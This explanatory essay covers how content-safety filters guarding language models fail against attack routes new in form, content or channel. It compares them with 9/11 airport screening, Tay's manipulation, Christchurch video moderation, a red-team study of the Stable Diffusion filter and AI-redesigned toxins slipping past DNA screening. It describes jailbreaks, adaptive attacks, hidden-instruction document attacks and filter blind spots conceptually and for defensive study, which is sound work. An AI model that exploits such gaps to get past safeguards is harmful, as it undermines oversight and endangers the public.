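# Testing content-safety filters against attacks they were not built for

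## What is a content-safety filter, and what makes an attack route new?

A content-safety filter is a program, separate from the AI model it protects, that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks or reroutes whatever it classifies as dangerous. Researchers and companies also call these programs classifiers, guardrails or guard models. Most of the models they protect are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The dangerous content ranges from hate speech to help with chemical or biological weapons.

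Developers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese security company Sangfor and two universities, gives two reasons for adding a separate filter. Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, so it is expensive to change, and once somebody gets round it, nothing else blocks the request. A filter can be far smaller than the model it guards, and a developer can retrain it without changing that model.

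A filter learns from examples of misuse that its developers already know about or can imagine. How well it blocks other kinds of misuse is a separate question and is harder to measure.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a student asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless and common, but it is close to a subject that a chemical-weapons filter has to screen for.

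The input filter runs first, before there is an answer to check, so it classifies the student's message from the question alone. If it blocks the message, the model never receives it. Otherwise, the model reads the message along with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the chatbot's operator, and may still decline because of its refusal training.

If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. LLMs write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter that computes a new score at every token and stops the answer as soon as a score passes a set limit. This filter receives only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the user's question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the input filter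 with an "exchange classifier", which first checks the question and then checks each new stretch of the answer together with the question. (Both papers come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.) The system also uses probes, which are very small classifiers that work on the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it runs) instead of on the text. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe adds almost no computation.

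A filter has to run on all traffic, so the amount of compute it uses matters. Cunningham and colleagues arrange their classifiers in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens everything, and the second is more accurate but uses more compute, so it checks only what the first has flagged. A first-stage flag doesn't cause a refusal by itself, so the first stage can flag more harmless traffic. In one version, it sent about a tenth of the traffic to the second stage.

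What the student would notice after a block depends on the product. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a block can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, and the programmer can have the same request sent to another Claude model. A blocked user may well get a weaker answer instead of none. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when the biology filter on the Claude Fable 5 model fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill.

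The last layer is the review of stored logs. Reviewers and their programs can find patterns across many conversations that no single conversation would show, such as an account that has set off the filter forty times in a week. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists this layer as "offline detection and threat disruption", alongside model refusals and system-level classifiers. Log review cannot stop an answer that has already gone out, but it can lead to a closed account or a better filter.

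*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six ways developers can intervene. Only two, the input guard and the output guard, are filters in the sense used here. The others include rewriting the user's prompt before the model receives it and steering the model while it generates a response.

An attack has to get past both the filter and the model. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), formally defines an attack as successful if and only if the guardrail returns "allow" and a judge finds the model's response harmful. An attack therefore fails if the filter allows the request but the model refuses it, or if the model complies but the output filter blocks its response.

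### How developers make a filter

Building a filter begins with a written policy. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution, and it lists both what the filter should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues print part of such a policy for chemical weapons, which permits "explaining high-school chemistry" and prohibits "acquiring restricted chemicals."

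The filter then needs labelled examples to learn from. People can collect and label these by hand, but Sharma and colleagues use a language model to write most of them: requests in every category of the policy, then harmful and harmless answers to each. They create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and they use another program to generate further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They also add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests, because a filter trained only on harmful examples would flag harmless requests too.

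Training adjusts the filter until its scores agree with the labels. An output filter must classify an answer before it is complete, so Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict, from the first few tokens onward, whether the *whole* answer will be harmful. One version uses the highest score so far as the running verdict, because a stopped answer can't be restarted.

What comes out is a score, say between 0 and 1. Somebody then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Take an invented test with 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, scored by one filter and cut at two different thresholds:

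| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 9,980 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 150 | 9,850 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and a false positive is a harmless item that it blocks. Lowering the threshold on the same filter raises recall from 80% to 95%, but it also raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 1.5%.

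Lowering the threshold blocks more harmless requests for each harmful one it catches in real traffic than in a test, because harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 then catches 15 more of them and wrongly blocks about 13,000 more harmless requests. This is why developers often set a false-positive rate first and accept the recall that results. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

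Even basic questions can trigger false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" caused a user to be switched to a weaker model. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some biology requests that are probably harmless.

Some products leave the setting to the customer. Microsoft offers low, medium and high severity levels for categories such as violence, and the low setting flags everything from low severity upward. (Its documentation calls that setting the "least restrictive", which appears to be the wrong way round: a control that flags mild content as well as severe content restricts more.)

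### New form, new content, new channel

An attack route is a way of getting forbidden output past a filter, defined by the form of the request, its subject and the channel it uses. A route is new to a filter if it was absent from the filter's training data, written policy and tests. The new part can be the form, the subject or the channel.

Imagine a bakery with a chatbot and a secret sourdough recipe. The owner writes a policy that forbids giving out the recipe, and trains a filter on a few hundred plain English requests for it.

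A customer now asks for the recipe in classical Chinese. The policy covers this request, and anyone who could read it would know how to handle it. The filter may handle it wrongly because its training included nothing similar. This attack is new in *form*. Ming and colleagues describe such attacks as familiar intent in an "unfamiliar form", and rewriting in classical Chinese is one of the cases Sangfor encountered.

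Another customer asks, in plain English, what the bakery pays its flour supplier. The owner would hate to see that answered but never thought of it, so neither the policy nor the training data covers it. This is new *content*, with no disguise for the filter to detect. Ming and colleagues describe a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling passing through its filter. The requests were worded in an ordinary way, but nobody had trained the filter on gambling, so the fault was arguably in the policy rather than the filter.

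Then the owner lets the chatbot open files and send e-mail. The filter still checks only the chat window, so it misses a recipe sent by e-mail. This is a new *channel*. The filter might recognise the recipe in any language if it also checked outgoing e-mail.

Channels have multiplied as chatbots have turned into agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases. Depending on the settings, Microsoft's filters for agents can scan at four points: the user's message, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a customer applies violence controls to user messages and final outputs but not to tool calls or tool responses, so the filter doesn't scan anything that passes between agent and tool for violence. The agent's settings also completely override those of the underlying model, so strict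 settings on the model don't carry over to the agent. The filters do not apply to audio models.

Attacks can also come from outside material. Microsoft distinguishes attacks that a user types from "document attacks", where somebody hides instructions in a document, e-mail or web page that the model will later read. The user may be innocent, and a filter that checks only the user's words will miss the attack.

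A long conversation is a less obvious channel for an attack. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they examine single tokens, a whole message, or a whole session at once. A filter that judges one message at a time will miss a harm that no single message contains. Training data can leave the same gap. Each record that Sangfor's system generates to train its filter contains one request, with or without its answer, so none shows a harm that builds up over many turns.

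The three kinds can combine, and the borders between them aren't sharp. Novelty also depends on the filter. A request in French isn't new to a filter whose developers translated their training examples into French, but it may be new to the bakery's filter. The kinds still need different fixes. Training on more disguised examples will help with a new form, but it won't add a missing entry to a policy or switch on a scan of tool calls.

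### The same filter, a different mix

Now suppose that a filter catches 95% of known attacks and 30% of new ones. (The figures are invented.) Its overall recall depends on how many of the attacks are new. If *q* is that share, then

recall = 0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.30 × *q*

The same filter catches 88.5% of attacks when one in ten is new, and 62.5% when half are new.

Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 of them new, the filter misses 45 known ones and 70 new ones. New attacks make up a tenth of the attempts but about 60% of what gets through. A developer who tests only on known attacks would correctly report that the filter catches 95% of them. At that rate, 50 of the 1,000 attacks would get through, but the filter in use lets through 115, more than twice as many.

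So a recall figure describes a filter together with a set of attacks, and attackers get to choose the second part.

### Red teams and jailbreaks

Developers use red teams to try to find the gaps before attackers do. The term comes from security work. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" so that the defenders can improve. In AI, a red team may consist of people, programs, or both.

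A red team usually hunts for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI system to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a whole area. Universality matters because of the threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, with what means and for what purpose. Sharma and colleagues have in mind a non-expert who wants to make a weapon. This person needs detailed answers to many separate questions and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works reliably on nearly every question would help them much more than one lucky answer.

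Definitions of "most" vary, however. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition but write "a majority". Anthropic's contests have required more than either, with one asking for answers to all ten questions and another for all eight. A jailbreak that gets seven answers out of eight would be universal under the looser wording but would not win the second contest. The required level of detail also varies. One standard counts an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the marks of an answer from an unguarded model. A red team's finding of "no universal jailbreak" depends on these cut-offs, so it should be read alongside them.

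It also matters whether the attacks can change during the test. A static attack is fixed in advance, like the 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated for one test and ran against a guarded and an unguarded model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from what the filter blocks and tries again. People can do this, and now programs can too. In the formula above, a static test keeps *q* at the value the tester chose, while an adaptive attacker keeps raising it by moving towards attacks the filter misses.

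Adaptive tests differ in how much help they give the attacker. Anthropic did not change the filter during its public contest, and it gave participants an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have no such grader, and the developer could update the filter during the attack.

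## When did airport screening guard against the wrong threat?

For half a century, airport checkpoints have faced attackers who adapt. On 11 September 2001, nineteen al Qaeda hijackers boarded four aircraft at three US airports, and screening stopped none of them. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official US inquiry into the attacks, found a lot of careless work. But much of the system would have let the hijackers through even if everyone had done their job, because its designers had planned for a different kind of attacker.

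### The attacker the FAA expected

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the security rules that airlines and airports had to carry out. According to the 9/11 Commission, the FAA considered sabotage a greater threat than hijacking, partly because nobody had hijacked a domestic flight in a decade. The agency also believed that aircraft were more vulnerable to explosives than to guns, and that a bomb would kill more people than a hijacking.

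Recent history fitted this view. The last major terrorist attack on a US airliner had been the bombing of Pan Am 103 in 1988, and a plot that police broke up in Manila in 1995 had also relied mainly on bombs. A presidential commission under Vice President Al Gore also concentrated on explosives, and its final report, from 1997, does not discuss suicide hijackings.

In this threat model, a bomber wanted to live, so he would check in a bag and stay off the plane, while a hijacker wanted to bargain. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA in 2001, said at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004) that the system relied on the assumption that political hijackers would release their passengers after landing at a safe haven.

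### What happened to the people CAPPS selected

Airlines ran the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS) under FAA rules. It scored passengers from their booking data to pick out those who might be dangerous. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) explains that FAA intelligence staff based the criteria on the characteristics of terrorists who had already attacked commercial aviation. The program also chose some passengers at random, and check-in agents could add others, such as people without proper identification.

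Selection affected only a passenger's checked bags, which the airline either screened for explosives or kept off the aircraft until the passenger had boarded. Holding the bags could stop a bomber who wouldn't fly with his own bomb, but not an attacker who was willing to die. Scanning a suitcase for explosives could not find a weapon in the passenger's pocket.

Selected passengers once had their hand luggage put through extra screening too. The 9/11 Commission found that this requirement ended when the system was computerised in 1997, although the National Research Council still described it in 1999. The FAA dropped it mainly because of concerns about discrimination and queues. The agency also still thought the main threat was a saboteur who would not be on the plane.

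CAPPS did notice many of the hijackers. According to the 9/11 Commission, ten of the nineteen were selected passengers. Mohamed Atta, the operational leader, seems to have been a random pick, and a check-in agent added two others because of their identification, so the criteria themselves account for seven at most. By January 2004 the Commission's staff had traced what happened to nine of the ten:

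| What selection led to | Hijackers |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they had checked no bags | 4 |
| A scan of their checked bags for explosives | 3 |
| A hold on their bags until they had boarded | 2 |

A more accurate profile would not have helped, because even if CAPPS had selected all nineteen hijackers, the same rules would have sent them to the ordinary checkpoint with their hand luggage.

### Small knives and cooperative crews

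The checkpoint's metal detectors were set to find guns and large knives. The airlines' FAA-approved operations guide let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. The FAA did not consider such knives menacing, most local laws allowed them, and finding them would have required much more sensitive detectors. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives failed partly because false alarms would have lengthened the queues.

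The guide prohibited box cutters but didn't explain how to tell one from a permitted "pocket utility knife". One supervisor at Logan airport in Boston understood the rule to allow a box cutter only if its blade was removed, but any other short knife with its blade in place.

Dulles, near Washington, was the only airport with checkpoint video among those the hijacked flights left from on September 11, 2001. The recording shows that three of the five hijackers of American Airlines Flight 77 set off the first metal detector, and two of them also set off the second. Screeners checked both men with a hand-held detector and let them go, and they tested one man's shoulder bag for traces of explosives. The 9/11 Commission's staff said their "best working hypothesis" was that a number of the hijackers were carrying permitted knives. A screener who found such a knife was supposed to give it back.

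On board, the crew followed the Common Strategy, the FAA's instructions for a hijacking. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 4*, they were to delay systematically and, if necessary, give the hijackers what they asked for. The aim was to land the plane so that police or soldiers could take over. The strategy assumed that hijackers make demands, usually for asylum or the release of prisoners, and that "suicide wasn't in the game plan".

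These instructions also weakened the physical barriers. When somebody proposed reinforced cockpit doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee objected that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. The government had 33 armed air marshals, who flew on domestic routes only when travelling to or from an international flight.

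The FAA called this a layered defence, meaning that if one layer failed, another would make up for it. That works when the layers fail for different reasons. Here the bag checks, crew training and air marshal postings were all based on a similar picture of the attacker, so one wrong assumption could make several fail at once.

### What covert tests had found

The FAA regularly tested screeners by sending agents through checkpoints with hidden guns, other standard test objects and simulated bombs. In one type of test, screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to a summary held by NCJRS, a US Justice Department reference service. Later figures are not public because the FAA classed its results as sensitive from 1997.

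GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, lists rapid staff turnover among the causes. Turnover at large airports often exceeded 100% a year, so a screener might well leave before getting good at a dull and difficult job.

The response was slow. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to certify the companies that supplied screeners, and the Gore commission endorsed the idea in 1997. The FAA had still not finished the rule on 11 September 2001. In April 2000 the GAO had told Congress that the agency's other remedies were behind schedule too. Many officials, meanwhile, took the decade without a domestic hijacking or bombing as evidence that the checkpoints worked. (The problem outlasted the FAA's role in screening, since covert tests from 2015 on again found screeners missing weapons.)

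The airport results are weak evidence that the tests predicted the attack and that managers ignored them. The 9/11 Commission reports that in the two years before the attacks, screeners at Newark met or exceeded the national average on every measure. Dulles was below average on metal detectors and X-rays, and Logan was below average only on metal detectors. The hijackers got through the checkpoints at all three airports. FAA red teams had run no special assessments of Logan's checkpoints in that period.

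The tests measured how often screeners found forbidden objects. A screener with a perfect score would still have returned a three-inch knife to its owner, because the rules allowed it. The 9/11 Commission staff believed that the hijackers had planned for this and "did not count on a sloppy screener". Better screening might still have helped a little. For example, a flight attendant on American Airlines Flight 11 reported what seemed to be Mace, which passengers could not carry without the airline's permission.

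### Shoes, liquids and underwear

Congress passed an aviation security law in November 2001. Its main measures were federal screeners, explosives screening for every checked bag, air marshals on high-risk flights and hardened cockpit doors (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The doors and marshals were a response to the September 11 hijackings, while the baggage rule dealt with the bomb in the hold that the FAA had feared all along. *Airport Policy News*, a newsletter from the Reason Foundation think tank, later complained of a "huge inconsistency" between the explosives screening of all checked bags and the use of ordinary X-rays elsewhere.

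On 22 December 2001, the next attacker, Richard Reid, tried to set off explosives in his shoes in the cabin of a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Checkpoints used metal detectors, which were a poor defence against an explosive with little or no metal. US screeners began asking some passengers to take off their shoes. In 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over screening, made this compulsory for nearly everyone and kept the rule until 2025.

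In August 2006, British police arrested a group that planned to take liquid explosives onto transatlantic flights in soft-drink bottles. Screeners looked for weapons and recognisable bomb parts, and their X-ray machines could not reliably distinguish a dangerous liquid from a drink. Surveillance uncovered the plot before anyone reached an airport. Authorities at once banned almost all liquids from the cabin, then relaxed the ban within weeks to allow small containers in a clear bag.

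On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate explosives in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The device burned him but did not destroy the aircraft, and passengers and crew stopped him. He too had gone through a metal detector. In response, the TSA sped up its rollout of body scanners, which can reveal non-metallic objects under clothing, and made its pat-downs more thorough.

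Reid and Abdulmutallab both wore bombs that contained little metal. The shoe rule dealt with only one hiding place, so an attacker could choose another. Body scanners cover more hiding places, but not the inside of the body. The rule on liquids was broader from the start because it limited a whole class of material, but it also affected almost every passenger.

None of these three plots killed anyone, and no checkpoint found any of the bombs. Screening may still deserve some credit if it forces attackers to use small, awkward devices that fail more often. Three cases are too few to show whether that happened.

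### Metal detectors did reduce hijackings

US airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, after years of frequent hijackings. The screening worked against this familiar attack. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article, describes a 1978 study in which the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings after the metal detectors arrived.

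The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler asked which methods attackers turned to next. They reasoned that terrorist groups, like businesses, have limited resources and will switch methods when one requires more of them. Their 1993 paper, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and evaluated six policies.

Their method combines two tools. A vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of *all* types, so it can pick up a fall in hijackings that goes with a rise in kidnappings. An intervention analysis adds a switch for each policy, which is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. In its general form, such a model is

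*y*ₜ = *A*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*ₚ*y*ₜ₋ₚ + *Cx*ₜ + *e*ₜ

where *y*ₜ lists the attacks of each type in quarter *t*, and *x*ₜ lists the policy switches. *C* contains the immediate effects of the policies, the *A* terms carry effects forward from earlier quarters, and *e*ₜ is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

The central result in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* is that metal detectors reduced skyjackings and attacks on diplomats but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and sieges. Some attack types were therefore substitutes, with one rising as another fell. Others were complements and moved together, so attacks on diplomats could also fall after an airport measure.

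Two earlier papers by the same economists and Jon Cauley support the same conclusion, though they are hardly independent evidence. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies and found metal detectors the most successful. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) likewise found that skyjackings fell while other hostage-taking rose. International agreements had no discernible effect.

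The size of these effects is uncertain. The detectors arrived all at once, with only about 20 quarters of data beforehand, so a model's estimate of their effect could easily include the effects of other changes from the same time. One such change was a February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to punish or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Havana. Counts of incidents also don't show whether the switch caused more deaths than it prevented.

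Later reviews support the finding that metal detectors reduce hijackings. One systematic review, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found that they may also displace attacks to other kinds, but that there is almost no high-quality evidence on counter-terrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, classes airport metal detectors and passenger screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

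### "Guarding against the last attack"

Critics often accuse airport security of guarding against the last attack. The 9/11 Commission staff similarly said that most features of the system had developed in response to specific incidents rather than in anticipation of them. The CAPPS selection criteria and the shoe rule both fit that description.

The phrase is a weak general explanation, though. Hijacking was an old form of attack, and by 2001 officials thought they had beaten it. Liquid explosives were not new in 2006 either, because the Manila plotters had planned to use them eleven years earlier. In both cases the defenders would have done better to pay *more* attention to past attacks. Metal detectors, which guarded against hijackings like those of the 1960s and early 1970s, were probably the most successful measure.

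It makes more sense to judge the screening by what people knew at the time, and they had certainly thought of suicide hijackings. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* describes an FAA intelligence paper from August 1999 that listed a suicide hijacking among the possible plots. The analysts thought it unlikely because it would leave the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners, and they called it "an option of last resort". In 1998, the White House official Richard Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists flew a Learjet full of explosives towards Washington.

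Nobody developed the idea of a suicide hijacking. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not work through such a plot from the attacker's side, even though suicide attacks were already common in the Middle East. The 9/11 Commission believes this exercise would soon have shown that the plotters lacked a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have become a warning sign. The FAA could also have checked each security layer against the same plot, and might have seen the need to search the passengers CAPPS selected and to retrain crews. Searches alone would not have been enough, because the rules still allowed short knives.

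The threat was harder to recognize at the time than it seems in hindsight. JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security [9/11 Commission]* (2005) notes that the FAA had at least 52 warnings and pieces of intelligence about al Qaeda between April and September 2001, none specific enough to call for particular precautions. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports.

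Other gaps could have been found without imagination. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while TIPOFF, the State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists, had some 60,000, including two of the hijackers. The FAA had access to part of TIPOFF but apparently found it too difficult to use, and its longtime security chief had not heard of the list until a public hearing in 2004. The unfinished certification of screening companies was another such gap. The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, since al Qaeda replaced operatives who could not enter the country.

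The Common Strategy of cooperating with hijackers came from decades of experience with scores of hijackings, which were more likely to end peacefully the longer they lasted. In many of those cases, a crew that fought back would probably have got people killed. Cooperation was reasonable, but the strategy had no fallback for a hijacker who wanted to crash the plane. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 abandoned it within about half an hour of the hijacking, after hearing by telephone about the World Trade Center. They attacked the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania.

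## What happened when online moderation and DNA-order screening met a new kind of case?

Software that screens online posts, pictures and synthetic DNA orders has failed in some of the same ways as the airport checkpoints. In each of the four cases below, the software's owner or an outside researcher published some account of what it missed. The accounts vary a lot in quality. Microsoft explained its failure in a few sentences, while Facebook gave counts and a timeline.

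### Tay, March 2016

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn about language from its conversations. According to Fortune (2016), internet pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, began offensive conversations with Tay within 24 hours, and it was soon posting racist and sexist tweets. Microsoft shut it down.

Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised in a blog post. He wrote that the company had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't say what the oversight was. PCWorld reported a common belief that users had told Tay to repeat abusive phrases, which it then learned.

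If that is right, the tweets were ordinary abuse, which a hate-speech filter should have recognised. The channel was unusual, because Tay used strangers' messages as material for its later answers. But Microsoft did not publish what its safeguards covered, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter failed, whether it was applied in the wrong place, or whether there was no filter for this. PCWorld reported that the company planned to bring Tay back once it had fixed the vulnerability.

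### The Christchurch video, March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's automatic systems did not flag the broadcast. The company removed the video "within minutes" of being contacted by the New Zealand police, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019).

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, published a fuller account a few days later. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and fewer than 200 people watched it live. None of them reported it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and about 4,000 people had seen the video before Facebook took it down.

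Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, blames the missed broadcast on a shortage of training data. Facebook had many thousands of examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, and its systems worked well on those. It had very little footage of attacks like this one, which are rare. Rosen adds that live-streamed video games can look similar, and if the system flagged thousands of them, reviewers might miss a real shooting.

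User reports ran into a different problem. Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, because there might be time to send help. In 2018 it extended this fast track to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if somebody reported them for suicide, the danger it had been concentrating on. The people who reported the Christchurch video after the broadcast chose other reasons, so their reports went through other procedures. Facebook had designed the fast track around one familiar danger, a weakness it shared with the airlines' extra screening of checked bags.

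People then uploaded copies of the video. Facebook banned it, even for people who shared it to condemn the attack, and used matching software to find copies. The software turns the banned video into a kind of fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in new uploads. This works without analyzing what the video shows, but a copy no longer matches if someone has altered it enough.

In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared. So the software stopped roughly 80% of the copies Facebook knows about. The true share is lower if Facebook missed any.

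Facebook knew the video well by this time, but about one copy in five still got past the first check. Rosen attributes this to the more than 800 visibly different versions Facebook was dealing with. Some people edited the video to defeat the matching, while many others altered it by accident, for example by filming a television screen with a phone. Propaganda from groups such as ISIS had been easier to match because fewer people shared it and news channels didn't rebroadcast it.

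During the response, Facebook added experimental software that matched the soundtrack, which could catch copies whose picture had changed too much for visual matching. Rosen also promised to look at detecting live violence faster and to consider adding categories to the fast track. He rejected a broadcast delay, partly because it would slow down the user reports that Facebook relied on. Later that month, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would also strengthen the rules on who could use live video, the German broadcaster DW reported.

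### The Stable Diffusion image filter, 2022

In August 2022, the company Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It included a filter that blacked out any image it classified as unsafe. The filter's code was public, but its developers had not documented what it was supposed to block. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the code.

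The filter uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns both pictures and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP places a picture close to phrases that describe it. The filter stores vectors for 17 forbidden concepts and measures how near each new image comes to them. If *v* is the vector of the image and *c*ᵢ is the vector of concept *i*, the filter blocks the image when

cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for at least one *i* from 1 to 17

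where the cosine is close to 1 for vectors that point the same way, and *t*ᵢ is the threshold for that concept. Three more vectors work differently. An image close to one of these "special care" concepts isn't blocked for that reason alone, but it makes the filter apply lower thresholds to the other 17.

The developers published the vectors without the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were about nudity or sex, and when the researchers made violent images, the filter let them through.

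The special care concepts all described children. They were meant to make the filter stricter, but they did so only for sexual content, so violent images of children passed too. In the formula, they lower the thresholds for sexual concepts, which has little effect on an image that is far from those concepts.

The filter also made mistakes with sexual content, which it was built to detect. It missed some sexual images, and it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When the researchers put Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz in the same scene, it blocked none. Better training or better thresholds might fix errors like these, but they would not make the filter catch violence, because its policy did not cover violence.

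Outside testers had little time to notice that the filter didn't cover violence. Stability AI released the model to the public 12 days after giving it to researchers, and developers added the filter only three days before the public release. Because the filter's list was hidden, companies that built products on Stable Diffusion also couldn't see that they needed a second filter for violence.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect, and that they had hidden the phrases to spare users from reading explicit language. The researchers thought this point was fair but insufficient. They recommended public documentation, a running list of known failures and a contact for reporting new ones. They also thought that removing harmful pictures from the training data would work better than any output filter. Stability AI partly did this for version 2.0 in November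 2022 by filtering out adult images, but that change again targeted sexual content.

### How sellers screen orders for DNA

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) describes how, before an order ships, software compares it with databases of sequences from toxins and dangerous pathogens. Maintaining these databases takes substantial work because governments do not organise their control lists by sequence. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has taken on part of this work.

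*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) explains that DNA-screening software usually searches a large database for the closest match to an order. If that match is a known sequence of concern, the software flags the order. Otherwise, the company can clear it. Companies may also check who the customer is.

This rule depends on dangerous sequences looking like the ones on the list. DNA encodes proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and a protein's function depends largely on the shape its chain folds into. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, and AI tools for protein design have made such chains easier to find, which is useful for medicine. Microsoft compares the process to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. In the terms used earlier for filters, a toxin redesigned this way is familiar content in a new form.

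### Screening tools and redesigned toxins

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann redesigned the poison ricin on a computer. They asked DNA companies (two according to Microsoft, four according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025)) to screen the redesigned sequences, and almost all of the sequences passed.

Jake Beal, whose team at the research company RTX BBN makes one of the screening tools, saw the same thing when he tested his own software on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin. He found that it searched for long stretches that matched a known toxin, and the altered versions no longer contained any. But they had mostly kept the parts that mattered for the protein's structure, so an updated tool could search for those instead.

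In the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested four screening tools. They generated roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and used software to estimate how closely each variant would keep the original's structure, as a rough guide to whether it might still work. They then translated the variants into DNA, ran them through the tools and compared what each tool flagged with what it should have flagged. The tools' makers used the results to write patches, and the team repeated the test.

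Before the patches, the tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Two tools did fairly well, one was mixed and one let most variants through, according to an Ars Technica article that Schneier quotes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* puts one tool's detection rate at about 23%. Makers updated three of the four tools.

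Sources give two figures for detection after the patches. eWeek gives an average of 72%. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) gives 97%, which matches the 3% miss rate in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025). The 72% probably refers to all variants and the 97% to those most likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues claim the improvement specifically for variants "more likely to retain wild type–like function", that is, to do what the natural protein does. Many of the others probably wouldn't fold properly, and the tools generally didn't flag them.

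So the 97% is the more useful figure, but it depends on a computer's estimate of which proteins would work. Nobody made any of the variants in a laboratory. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that making them would be an important check but might break international treaties on biological weapons.

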